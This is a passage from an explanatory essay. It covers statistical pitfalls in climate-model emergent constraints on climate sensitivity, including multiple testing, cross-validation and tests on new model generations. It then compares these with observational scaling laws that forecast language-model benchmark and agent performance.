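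Lewis, a critic of high estimates of ECS, disputes all four survivors. The two strongest, by Brient and Schneider and by Zhai and colleagues, have correlations of about −0.7 and rest on nearly the same idea, that low clouds respond to the temperature of the sea beneath them. Brient and Schneider tried several timescales and found that year-to-year variations correlated better with ECS than seasonal ones did, and they used variations with the seasonal cycle removed. Zhai and colleagues used the seasonal cycle and also found a strong correlation. The two studies disagreed sharply about whether four of the models match the observations. The explanation was credible but did not settle which timescale to use, and the result depended on that choice.

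Lewis also describes a more direct test. If a process controls both the predictor and ECS, changing that process in a single model should change both. Developers at the American laboratory GFDL varied their model's ECS widely by changing how it forms rain in convective clouds, but they found no clear observational grounds for preferring one version over another. Any predictor that stayed the same while ECS changed in this experiment cannot be a reliable guide to ECS, however good its explanation or strong its correlation across the ensemble.

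### The case for searching first

If researchers tested only what they could already explain, they would miss relations that nobody had thought of. Gilbert Walker, whose 1914 rule for multiple tests came out of his work on the Indian monsoon, went on to compare weather records from around the world. In the 1920s this search led him to describe a seesaw in air pressure between the Pacific and Indian Oceans, which he named the Southern Oscillation. He had no mechanism for it. Jacob Bjerknes supplied one in 1969, when he connected the pressure changes to the warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific known as El Niño. The Southern Oscillation is now one of the main foundations of seasonal forecasting.

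An explanation may also be missing because the theory is incomplete. Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, point out that there is still no complete theory of which predictors can be paired with which targets. They study constraints in which the predictor and the target both respond to the same change in heating. A predictor that captures the effect of the heating well will also predict almost any other response well. They suggest this may be why the literature contains so many relations with no obvious physical link, which other researchers have dismissed as spurious.

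Walker's successors could check his seesaw against decades of new weather, but someone who finds a predictor of ECS in CMIP5 has no new planets to observe and has to rely much more on finding a mechanism. Plausible mechanisms are easy to invent after the fact. Suppose a list has 20 accidental relations for every real one, and physicists can think of a good explanation for 90% of the real ones and 30% of the accidental ones. Keeping only the relations with an explanation still leaves nearly seven accidental ones for each real one. If the full list were instead tested by experiments inside a model, and 80% of the real relations and 5% of the accidental ones passed, about one accidental relation would remain for each real one. A later explanation is valuable mainly because it makes such experiments possible.

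Williamson and Sansom take the strictest view, advising against any use of constraints supported only by data mining. In their calculation for Ψ, assuming 50% confidence in the physical argument gives a 66% range for ECS of 1.6 to 4.1 °C, which is still narrower than the IPCC's old range and still centred near 2.8 °C. Anyone who uses the constraint, even cautiously, is therefore claiming to have learned something about the planet, and a correlation found by searching does not justify that claim. Searching can still serve as a first step, as Caldwell and colleagues recommend.

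### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). One side holds that the order cannot matter, because the theory and the evidence are the same in both cases. The other side points out that scientists are much more impressed by successful predictions.

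Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober proposed a middle position in *Prediction versus accommodation and the risk of overfitting* (2004). A theory with enough adjustable parts can be made to fit the random noise in a data set, and it will then predict new data badly. This can happen when someone fits a theory to data already in hand, but not when they predict the data without seeing them. Hitchcock and Sober conclude that prediction is valuable as a sign that the theory is not overfitted. If we can inspect the theory and see directly how much its author adjusted it, we learn nothing more from knowing whether the theory or the data came first.

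Ψ only partly meets this standard. Cox and colleagues predicted that it would rise with ECS, but they adjusted the window length to the data. They also published the results for other windows, so readers can judge the effect of that adjustment without knowing what they originally had in mind.

Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion from her idea of a severe test. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would probably have failed the test if it were false. Searching usually makes a test less severe, because a search is likely to turn up an apparent effect even when no real one exists. But some large searches still provide strong evidence. If police compare DNA from a crime scene with a database of a million people, and the chance of an accidental match is one in a billion per person, they can expect only 0.001 accidental matches, so any match they find is unlikely to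 be an accident.

Suppose two teams report the same climate predictor, with a correlation of 0.75 across the same 28 independent models. One team derived it from theory and tested nothing else, while the other found it among 41,741 candidates. The first team would get a correlation this strong by chance about once in 230,000 attempts. If the candidates are independent, about one in six searches like the second team's would produce at least one by chance. The data are identical, and the probabilities differ only because the second team had more results it could have reported. If the correlation were 0.95, the size of the search would hardly matter. Even with only 24 independent models, the expected number of chance correlations that strong among 41,741 candidates is less than one ten-millionth.

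Whether the explanation came before the correlation therefore matters only as evidence of how large the search was. A complete record of what a team tried would make the order irrelevant. Such records are rare, so an explanation published before the data existed remains one of the few visible signs that a search was small.

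## Testing a selected predictor on models left out of the search

A researcher who has no record of how many candidates she tried can still run a held-out test, checking her predictor on models she did not use to choose or fit it. A correlation that came only from the search should disappear in those models, however large the search was. In climate science, the hard part is finding models that are really new.

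### Cross-validation and the mistake that defeats it

With only 28 models, a test on models left out of the search has little power. If the researcher searches 20 models and keeps eight for the test, a correlation among the eight has to exceed 0.71 to be significant. A predictor with a true correlation of 0.6 would exceed that threshold only about a third of the time.

Cross-validation uses the models more efficiently. The researcher divides them into groups, or folds, leaves out one fold, fits the line to the rest and predicts the ECS of the models she left out. She repeats this until she has predicted every model once. In the extreme version, each fold is a single model. She then compares her errors with those of a simple guess:

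skill = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the ECS of model i, ŷᵢ is the prediction from the line fitted without that model, and ȳᵢ is the average ECS of the other models. A skill of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse.

The common mistake is to choose the predictor using all 28 models and leave models out only when fitting the line. Suppose 41,741 candidates are random numbers and the 28 models are independent. The best candidate will typically have a correlation of about 0.71 with ECS. Leaving out one model barely changes the line, and the omitted model will probably lie near the line because the researcher chose the candidate partly for fitting that model. The calculated skill is about 0.45, although random numbers cannot predict ECS.

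To avoid this, she has to repeat the whole search inside every fold. She leaves out one model, searches all 41,741 candidates on the other 27, fits the line to the best predictor and then predicts the model she left out. The best predictor still has a correlation above 0.7 among the 27, but its value for the remaining model is another random number. The skill is roughly −0.5, because a line fitted to noise gives worse predictions than the average does.

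In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman generated 5,000 random predictors for 50 cases in two equal classes. They kept the 100 predictors that correlated best with the class labels, then cross-validated a classifier built on those 100. The cross-validated error rate was 3%, although the true error rate was 50%.

Different folds will often select different predictors, so the resulting skill measures the search procedure rather than any one predictor. If the selected predictor changes whenever one model is left out, that is itself a reason to distrust the selection.

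Related models have to go into the same fold. In an ensemble of 14 independent models, each entered twice, leaving out one copy keeps the other in the search. The left-out copy will then lie as close to the line as the other does, and a worthless predictor will appear to have skill even if the researcher repeats the selection correctly. Schlund (2021), in *Constraining Uncertainties in Multi-Model Projections of the Future Climate with Observations*, left out one whole climate model at a time when testing a machine-learning method that predicts how much carbon plants will absorb in each part of the world. Leaving out random locations would have been a much easier test, because the method would have been trained on neighbouring locations from the same model.

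### A humidity predictor chosen on 16 models

If a researcher chose her predictor by looking at maps and thinking about physics, nobody can repeat the selection in every cross-validation fold. The alternative is to wait for the next generation of models and test the predictor on them. Caldwell and colleagues ask that a correlation also hold in other ensembles, citing Masson and Knutti's *Predictor Screening, Calibration, and Observational Constraints in Climate Model Ensembles* (2013), which uses climate sensitivity as its example.

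Caldwell and colleagues say that the constraint from *A Less Cloudy Future* (Fasullo and Trenberth, 2012) fails this test. Air that rises in the tropics sinks in the subtropics, creating very dry zones with few clouds. These zones strengthen each year during the northern summer monsoon, and Fasullo and Trenberth found that this seasonal change resembles the change models project for a warmer climate. A model whose dry zones are too moist today should therefore underestimate the future loss of cloud, and so have too low an ECS.

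Fasullo and Trenberth compared 16 models from CMIP3, the generation behind the IPCC's 2007 assessment, according to *Future warming likely to be on high side of climate projections* (2012), a news release from UCAR, which runs their laboratory. One predictor was the relative humidity from May to August about 6 to 9 kilometres up, between 10° and 25° south. Observed humidity in the dry zones was about 15 to 25%, while many models had 30% or more. The three models with the lowest ECS were also the least accurate, and the models closest to the observations included some of the most sensitive. Fasullo and Trenberth concluded that an ECS of around 4 °C fitted the observations best.

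Fasullo and Trenberth had a physical argument, but the models also influenced their choice of regions. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, note that they used the two regions where humidity correlated most strongly with ECS. If a cross-section of the atmosphere is equivalent to 50 independent locations, chance alone will produce, on average, one correlation stronger than about 0.57 across 16 independent models. Shell (2013), in *On Sensitivity Part II*, welcomed the method but pointed out that Fasullo and Trenberth had not calculated the cloud feedbacks, and that something else might control both humidity and clouds.

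Accounts of what happened in CMIP5 conflict. Caldwell and colleagues say the relation failed, citing a figure in Fasullo and Trenberth's supplement. A UCAR release describes the same supplement as a preliminary analysis in which the newer models behaved "in a similar fashion". UCAR does not specify which behaviour it means, and newer models could have similar humidity errors without those errors correlating with ECS. Caldwell and colleagues' statement is the better guide because it is about the correlation itself. Two later humidity predictors that Schlund and colleagues consider related have also done badly in newer models.

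### Eleven published constraints in CMIP6

Schlund and colleagues carried out the broadest test of this kind. They calculated 11 published constraints on ECS for up to 28 CMIP5 models and 42 CMIP6 models. All 11 had been proposed before CMIP6 output existed. The table shows how much of the variance in ECS each predictor explained.

| Predictor | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere, total | 41% | 16% |
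| Year-to-year response of low-cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% |
| Cloud cover in the tropics minus the southern middle latitudes | 38% | 18% |
| Rainfall error in the south-east Pacific | 33% | under 1% |
| Temperature variability (Cox and colleagues' Ψ) | 31% | 1% |
| Mixing, large-scale part | 28% | 3% |
| Humidity error over the tropical Pacific, south minus north | 24% | 6% |
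| Southern edge of the tropical circulation | 18% | under 1% |
| Mixing, small-scale part | 13% | 12% |
| Error in the vertical humidity profile | 8% | 5%, slope reversed |
| Seasonal response of low cloud to sea temperature | 5% | 62% |

Ten of the 11 predictors explained less in CMIP6, and the average share explained by those ten fell from 27% to 7%. Schlund and colleagues report that in an earlier test, Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein applied five older constraints to CMIP5 and only one passed.

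Eight of the 11 relations were significant at the 5% level in CMIP5 and five in CMIP6. Schlund and colleagues point out that five is still many more than chance would produce, but they treated all the models as independent, which they acknowledge is wrong. If CMIP6 contains only as much information as 19 independent models, the number of groups that Merrifield and colleagues found, a predictor has to explain 21% of the variance to be significant, and only the last one in the table does. A one-sided test is reasonable because the original studies predicted the direction of each relation. It lowers the threshold to 15%, which two more predictors meet.

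The 66% ranges for ECS were also 51% wider on average in CMIP6, but this is a poor measure of lost skill. The standard deviation of ECS among the models rose by 47%, from 0.74 to 1.08 °C, so a predictor that explained the same share of variance in both generations would still have given a much wider range. Schlund's thesis attributes the widening mainly to this larger spread.

Schlund and colleagues fitted a new line for each generation of models, which tests whether the correlation persists but not whether the old line still predicts well. Their published values for individual models allow the second test. For the contrast in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern middle latitudes, the CMIP5 line predicts the ECS of 40 CMIP6 models with a typical error of 1.07 °C, slightly better than the 1.20 °C from guessing the CMIP5 average for every model. The line's predictions are on average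 0.4 °C too low.

The last predictor in the table, from Zhai and colleagues, explained 38% of the variance in the CMIP5 models from the original study, but only 5% once Schlund and colleagues added 11 more models from the same generation. Among those 11 alone, the correlation had the wrong sign, with a magnitude of 0.13. Anyone who used the 11 models as a held-out test would have dropped this predictor, which later did best in CMIP6.

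The predictor's success in CMIP6 depends heavily on six of the 25 models with data. These six have the strongest cloud response and an ECS of 4.75 °C or more. Three are versions of the American model CESM2, a fourth began as an offshoot of CESM, and the other two come from the UK. Among the remaining 19 models, the predictor explains about 10% of the variance. Removing one end of the range weakens any correlation, but if the slope and scatter were the same throughout, the predictor should still have explained about 40%. But when only one model is kept from each obvious family, it explains 53% of the variance among the 16 models left, so duplicates alone did not create the relation.

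### Why a correlation declines in new models

A predictor can do worse in new models because its original correlation was an accident, because selection had exaggerated a real correlation, or because the models have changed.

If a correlation arose by chance and the new models are independent of the old ones, its value in the new models should be close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. If all 11 correlations arose by chance, about half should therefore change sign, but only one did. This is evidence that not all 11 were due to chance, but it is weaker than it would be with 11 independent predictors, because several of them overlap. For example, the total mixing index is the sum of the two other mixing predictors.

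A real correlation that selection has inflated should fall to its true value in models left out of the search and stay there, even if the models' physics does not change. Selection can't explain why the cloud-cover contrast did worse in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, because Volodin proposed it in 2008 using CMIP3, so neither later generation influenced his choice. Sampling error could explain the drop in its correlation from 0.62 to 0.43, which would be only about one standard error even if all the models were independent.

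The models themselves did change between generations. Suppose a predictor measures one feedback, such as the response of subtropical low clouds, and has a correlation of ρ with that feedback's contribution to ECS. If the other contributions vary independently of both, then

r(X, ECS) = ρ √w

where w is the share of the variance in ECS that comes from this feedback. With ρ at 0.8, a fall in w from 70% to 30% reduces the correlation from 0.67 to 0.44 and the variance explained from 45% to 19%. The predictor is as good a measure of its own feedback as before, but that feedback matters less for the differences between models.

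Schlund and colleagues think something like this happened. They cite work by Mark Zelinka and colleagues showing that subtropical clouds dominated the differences in cloud feedback in CMIP3 and CMIP5, while some of the high sensitivity in CMIP6 came from clouds over the Southern Ocean. They therefore recommend treating such constraints as estimates of one process rather than of ECS. This explanation can be tested by checking whether each predictor still correlates with its own feedback in CMIP6. If a predictor has lost that correlation too, its earlier correlation with ECS was probably an accident, or its proposed mechanism was wrong.

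### Inherited code

A new generation of models is only a partly independent test, because modelling centres revise their old models and seldom start again. If a model's clouds and ECS change little between generations, its point on the plot will hardly move, and part of any accidental pattern in the old points will survive. If the changes in predictor and target are unrelated, the correlation to expect among the successors is

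r_new ≈ ρ_X ρ_Y r_old

where ρ_X is the correlation between the old and new models' values of the predictor, and ρ_Y is the same for the target.

Schlund and colleagues' values allow a rough estimate of this effect. Fourteen of the CMIP5 models have an obvious successor in CMIP6, as MIROC5 does in MIROC6. Across these pairs, old and new values correlate at about 0.75 for the cloud-cover contrast and 0.73 for ECS. A purely accidental correlation of 0.7 in the older models would therefore still be about 0.39 among their successors and explain 15% of the variance. Four of the constraints in the table explain between 12% and 18% of the variance in CMIP6, so inheritance could account for much of their remaining explanatory power. It probably does not account for all of it, because many CMIP6 models have no close predecessor in the CMIP5 set. A stricter test would use only the models without one.

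The snow relation is far too strong for this explanation. If snow and albedo were inherited to the same degree as the cloud-cover contrast and ECS, an accidental correlation of 0.96 in CMIP3 would have fallen to about 0.53 in CMIP5, but the actual correlation was 0.86.

### When every ensemble agrees and the real climate differs

Bracegirdle and Stephenson (2013) warn that errors shared by all the models in an ensemble can also create a spurious constraint. Adding more models with the same error will not reveal it.

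*The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints*, by Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, illustrates this with an ensemble made from a single model. In 2005, Piani and colleagues analysed a very large set of variants of one climate model, found patterns in the simulated climate that correlated with ECS, and used observations to estimate the real value. The set was large enough to rule out chance, but the relation predicted ECS inaccurately for the separately built models in CMIP. The few settings that differed between variants controlled both the predictors and ECS, so the two had to be related, but only within that model's simplified physics.

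CMIP is more varied, but its models may also share simplifications, and there is no larger ensemble to check against. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a strong constraint may even indicate that the models represent a process too similarly.

Older climate models may have shared an error in how they simulated Southern Ocean clouds. As the air warms, ice in these clouds turns to liquid droplets, which reflect more sunlight and so reduce the warming. Schlund and colleagues report that this damping was strong in earlier generations of models and that changes in how models simulate these clouds weakened it in CMIP6, which may partly explain the higher ECS of many newer models. If the newer clouds are more realistic, the older models overstated the damping, and no correlation among them would have exposed this shared error. But this is not settled, because Schlund and colleagues also cite evidence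 that the most sensitive CMIP6 models may warm too fast.

Sanderson and colleagues argue that the danger is smaller when predictor and target are the same kind of quantity, as when past warming predicts future warming. A model that warms too quickly now will probably continue to do so whatever the cause, and the relation fails mainly if most models omit the same later change in the trend. Schlund and colleagues mention one such constraint, which uses recent warming to predict how much the planet will have warmed when carbon dioxide has doubled, before the climate reaches equilibrium. This constraint gave similar results in CMIP5 and CMIP6.

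## Predicting language model performance from other benchmarks

Climate scientists wait years for a new generation of models, and the new models still don't show what the real ECS is. Developers release new language models every few months, and researchers can score them on a hard task soon after, so a predictor that worked only by chance should fail quickly. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the observational scaling law, which predicts a model's score on one task from its scores on standard benchmarks. They did far less searching than the climate study of 41,741 candidates, though they made some choices after seeing which predicted well.

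### From computing power to capabilities

Earlier scaling laws predict performance from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Within one model family, a benchmark score Y between 0 and 1 roughly follows

logit(Y) = a + b log C

where C is the training compute and logit(Y) is ln(Y / (1 − Y)). This gives an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, on which the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off near 100%. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), David Owen found in 2024 that this was the most accurate shape for relating benchmark scores to scale.

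The constants a and b differ between families because developers use different data and methods. Families of openly available models usually have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. Ruan and colleagues wanted a single law that would hold across all families, so they assumed that a few underlying capabilities determine every score and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. With three capabilities, S₁, S₂ and S₃, the assumptions are

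score on benchmark i ≈ γᵢ₁S₁ + γᵢ₂S₂ + γᵢ₃S₃

Sₖ ≈ θₖ log C + νₖ, with different θₖ and νₖ for each family

logit(Y) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The first equation can be used to work out a model's capabilities from its benchmark scores, and the third to predict its performance on the target task from those capabilities. Neither equation involves compute, so the method also works for models such as GPT-4, whose developer has not published the compute figure.

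Ruan and colleagues collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks covered academic knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC-C), common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), mathematical word problems (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and what pronouns refer to in several languages (XWinograd).

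They estimated the capabilities by principal component analysis. The EOFs that Caldwell and colleagues used rely on the same mathematics, but here each component is a weighted mix of benchmarks instead of models. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three for about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

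Because the components are mixtures of benchmarks, the final formula can be written in terms of the original scores. For GSM8K problems, when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, it is

logit(Y) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

The right-hand side leaves out GSM8K because that is the score being predicted. Llama-2-70B, a model from Meta, scored 0.70 on MMLU and 0.30 on HumanEval. When these and its other scores are entered, the right-hand side comes to 0.42, which corresponds to a predicted 60% of problems solved. For Llama-2-7B, a smaller model in the same family, the formula gives 16%.

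### Why compressing the benchmarks limits the search

A researcher who searches thousands of candidates for the best predictor uses the target to choose among them. Ruan and colleagues calculated the components from the benchmark scores alone, so the target had no influence on how they combined the benchmarks. By contrast, the monsoon forecasters that DelSole described weighted each part of the ocean by its correlation with rainfall, which was their target.

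The target does determine the three β weights and the constant α. The effect of this freedom is easy to calculate for an ordinary linear regression. If k predictors are all unrelated to the target and there are n independent models, the regression will on average appear to explain

expected R² = k / (n − 1)

of the variance. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 models. If these were independent, three worthless components would explain 6.5% of the variance, while using all eight benchmarks separately would raise this to 17%. The best single predictor out of 41,741 worthless ones would typically explain about 33%.

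However, the 47 models belong to only 15 families. If they carried no more information than 15 independent models, three components with no predictive value would appear to explain 21% of the variance, and eight such benchmarks would appear to explain 57%. Compressing the benchmarks into a few components is therefore most useful when the models are closely related.

However, a skill that barely affects the eight benchmarks will be missing from the components, even if the target depends on it. Ruan and colleagues found that their predictions for one additional task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, did not follow the actual scores exactly. They suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the skills this task needs.

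These calculations compare the components with an unrelated target. With language models, a better fit than this is easy to get because their scores tend to rise together along a general factor. A good fit alone therefore does not show that the method has identified the particular skills a task requires.

### Tests on stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones. They fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and tested it on the other 30. They also calculated the components from the 47 alone, so that the test models did not help select or build the predictor.

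The first targets were tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models fail at them and larger ones seem to suddenly succeed. The four main examples were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. With many models on the same plot, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. In many cases, Ruan and colleagues could predict where the steep part would begin from models that did only slightly better than random guessing.

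They compared the errors of their predictions with those of predictions based on compute. The result depends on where they divide weaker models from stronger ones, so they varied the share of test models from 60% to 5% and added up the error over the whole range. On the emergent tasks, three components gave much lower errors than compute or model size in seven of eight set-ups. The components also predicted GSM8K scores better. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, compute gave reasonable predictions as well, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes some of the noise.

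Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on another set of 38 models and six harder benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date, fitted a curve to the older ones and predicted the scores of the newer ones. For each target benchmark, they calculated the first component without its scores or any later models. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points when predicting from the first component and 10.2 points when predicting from compute. This result, from a different team and mostly different benchmarks, supports the original finding, although the predictions are far from exact.

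The comparison with compute also somewhat favors the new method. Compute predicts performance poorly across model families because some developers use it much more efficiently than others, while a benchmark score already reflects the quality of the finished model. Outperforming compute therefore shows that benchmark scores contain useful information, but not that three components are the best way to use it.

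By the family labels in Ruan and colleagues' data, 17 of the 30 stronger models used for testing are larger versions of models among the 47 used for fitting. If a family has an unusual relation between its benchmark scores and the target, fitting the formula to its small models will help predict its large ones. The other 13, including the Llama 3 and Yi models, come from families the formula was not fitted to, so they provide a stricter test.

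### Choices that remained open

Ruan and colleagues could adjust their method in several ways after seeing the results. They tried one to four components and compared the errors on the test models. They kept three, partly because these accounted for 97% of the variation and partly because three "consistently yielded the best performance across most of our experiments". They therefore used the same models to help choose the method and to test it. Choosing among four options can exaggerate accuracy much less than choosing among thousands, and they published the results for all four.

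They also changed the set-up for the arithmetic tasks. With the usual cutoff, so many of the weaker models were already close to perfect that predicting the rest was trivial. They therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the benchmarks, since a model that can solve mathematical word problems can presumably do simple arithmetic. Both changes made the test harder, so they were probably not made to exaggerate the method's accuracy. They also reported that three components still predicted performance better than compute did with the original cutoff.

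According to the compute figures in their data, the lower limit left only 30 models from ten families for fitting. The resulting formula for subtraction looks odd. It gives XWinograd a weight of 34 and Winogrande a weight of −8, although both test how well models understand pronouns and neither involves arithmetic. For Llama-7B, one of Meta's early models, the formula predicts a subtraction score of 31%. If the model had scored three points higher on XWinograd and the same on everything else, the prediction would be 55%. Most of this sensitivity comes from the third component, which accounts for little of the variation in benchmark scores but has by far the largest weight in this formula. So a formula can predict well for models with the usual pattern of scores even if its individual weights mean very little.

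The evidence is weakest for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the best-performing 10% of models on each. This left only GPT-4 and Claude 2 as test cases on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, even though these models scored more than ten points above the rest.

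One or two close predictions are not much evidence. If a useless method produced guesses spread evenly from 10 points below the true score to 10 points above it, one guess in five would land within two points of it. When Ruan and colleagues held out 20% of the models on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the stronger ones. The abstract's claim that GPT-4's performance as an agent "can be precisely predicted" is therefore stronger than the evidence for it.

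### Predictions registered in advance

Preregistration is a better safeguard against such choices, because nobody can adjust an already published formula to suit models that come later. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published the formulas they had fitted and promised to check them on future models after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B, one of the most capable open models at the time.

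The predictions held up well on the four emergent tasks. For GSM8K they were reasonable, though somewhat off when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They were still better than predictions from compute. The September results do not include the two agent formulas, which most needed this check.

Some of these predictions were easy to get right. The formula for three-digit subtraction predicts 99.9% for Llama-2-70B, and most of the stronger models released a year later could be expected to do at least as well, so a forecast that they would be nearly perfect would hardly ever fail. Unscrambling words and answering in Persian are more informative tests because the predicted scores leave more room for error.

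Ruan and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks, and again found the predictions reasonable and better than those from compute. This time they fitted new formulas, chose a separate dividing line for each benchmark, and left out benchmarks that were too hard for the available models or too easy to predict. These results are useful but not preregistered.

Ruan and colleagues wanted to predict the scores of other language models, and after four months they had 20 new models on which to check their predictions. Climate scientists have no equivalent test, because they want to predict a quantity for the real planet, not for another model.

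New language models can still differ from old ones in ways that break the relation. Developers may change how they train models, or benchmark questions may leak into the training data, which raises a model's benchmark scores without making it more capable. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such leaks. The advantage over climate science is that researchers can discover when the relation fails and refit the formula.

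### Forecasting what agents will do

An observational scaling law requires a new model's benchmark scores, so it cannot forecast the performance of a model that does not exist yet. Pimpale and colleagues added a step that predicts how capable the best models will be at a future date.

They compared six ways of forecasting. Two predicted the benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then converted it to a score with a sigmoid. This measure was either the first principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

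| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date worked better than compute in both two-step methods. It has no direct effect on a model, but it reflects both the greater compute and the better training methods behind newer models. The differences in the table are uncertain, because few models are among the best at any one time and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Choosing the lowest of six errors also makes the chosen method look a little better than it is. Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which is based on Elo ratings, because almost all of the leading models had a rating while many lacked the necessary benchmark scores.

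They then forecast January 2026 results on three agent benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (real programming problems), Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) and RE-Bench (AI research tasks). An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the program that gives the language model its tools and instructions. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the SWE-Bench Verified problems with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They therefore made separate forecasts for simple and highly optimised scaffolds.

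| Benchmark | Forecast with a simple scaffold | Forecast with the best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 0.73 | – |

Later scores on SWE-Bench Verified suggest that the forecast for the best scaffolds was too high and the forecast for a simple scaffold was too low. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the best-scaffold forecast for January 2026. With mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, the same model solved about 74% of the problems, 20 points more than the simple-scaffold forecast. The comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, but it suggests that the models themselves improved faster than expected and came to depend less on elaborate scaffolds.

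Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this might happen. They fitted their curves mainly to models that had improved through larger training runs, and they expected their forecasts to be too low because developers were beginning to train models to reason at length before answering. Backtesting on older models could not have revealed the problem, because almost none of them had been trained to reason this way.

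The paper's central estimate for when an agent would match human experts on RE-Bench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide is hard to prove wrong and of limited use for planning, though it fairly reflects how few data points there were.

### Four skills and a range for each prediction

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built a more complete statistical model in December 2025. It covers 12 benchmarks and 285 language models from 170 families, counting a base model and its instruction-tuned version as separate families. They assume that each model has several hidden skills, which depend on its family, its size s and the amount of training text t:

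skill = family's starting level + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ (log s)(log t)

A sigmoid then converts a weighted mix of the skills into an expected benchmark score. For multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score a model would get by guessing, such as 25% when there are four options. Actual scores scatter around the expected score, more widely on some benchmarks than on others.

Cai and colleagues chose the number of skills using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each additional constant. The criterion fell sharply up to three skills and levelled off after four, so they chose four. This is more principled than picking the number of components that gives the best predictions for the test models. They tied each skill to one benchmark, which makes the skills easier to interpret as mathematics, following instructions, common sense and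 logical reasoning. Mathematical skill depended more on the amount of training text, while common sense depended more on model size.

Cai and colleagues' main practical advance is to give a range with each prediction. Ruan and colleagues had calculated confidence intervals for some of their curves, but these were not central to their method. Cai and colleagues calculated 95% prediction intervals for models left out of the fit, including Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and nearly all the intervals contained the actual score. The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Larger models do not score consistently higher on these two benchmarks.

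The test was easier than predicting the performance of a model from a new family, because the fit included smaller models from every test family. A researcher needs these smaller models to estimate the family's starting level. The method is therefore useful to a developer who has tested small versions of a model and wants to know how a large one will perform. It is less useful for a new family whose size and training data are secret, and in that case using benchmark scores alone has an advantage.

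Cai and colleagues criticise the earlier method for using a separate scaling constant for every combination of family and benchmark, which they say leads to poor predictions. This does not accurately describe Ruan and colleagues' equations, in which the constants that differ between families relate compute to the three capabilities and are the same for all benchmarks. Predictions from benchmark scores do not use these constants.

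### Tests in 2026

Two studies from 2026 offer evidence on how well the approach works for newer models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* examined how leading closed models with known compute scored on the hardest part of GPQA. It fitted a sigmoid to the highest scores reached at each level of compute and compared it with a much more flexible curve. The two curves were largely similar, which supports using a sigmoid for advanced models. But the study used compute as the predictor, so it did not test whether other benchmarks predict GPQA.

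*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) addresses a more practical obstacle, missing scores. Ruan and colleagues needed almost complete scores on the same benchmarks for every model, but developers of leading models each publish results for a different selection. The paper's table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks is 76.7% empty, and some benchmarks have scores for only two models, which is too few to fit three weights and a constant. The paper's method, BenchPress, instead estimates each missing score from all the scores available for that model.

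BenchPress gave better results than an observational scaling law on this table. The study suggests this is partly because BenchPress can use every available score. But when the table already contains models of similar strength, filling a gap is easier than forecasting. The study states that Ruan and colleagues' approach is better suited to predicting the performance of a model stronger than all the others, which matters most for anticipating new capabilities.

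## What counts as chance when all benchmarks rise together

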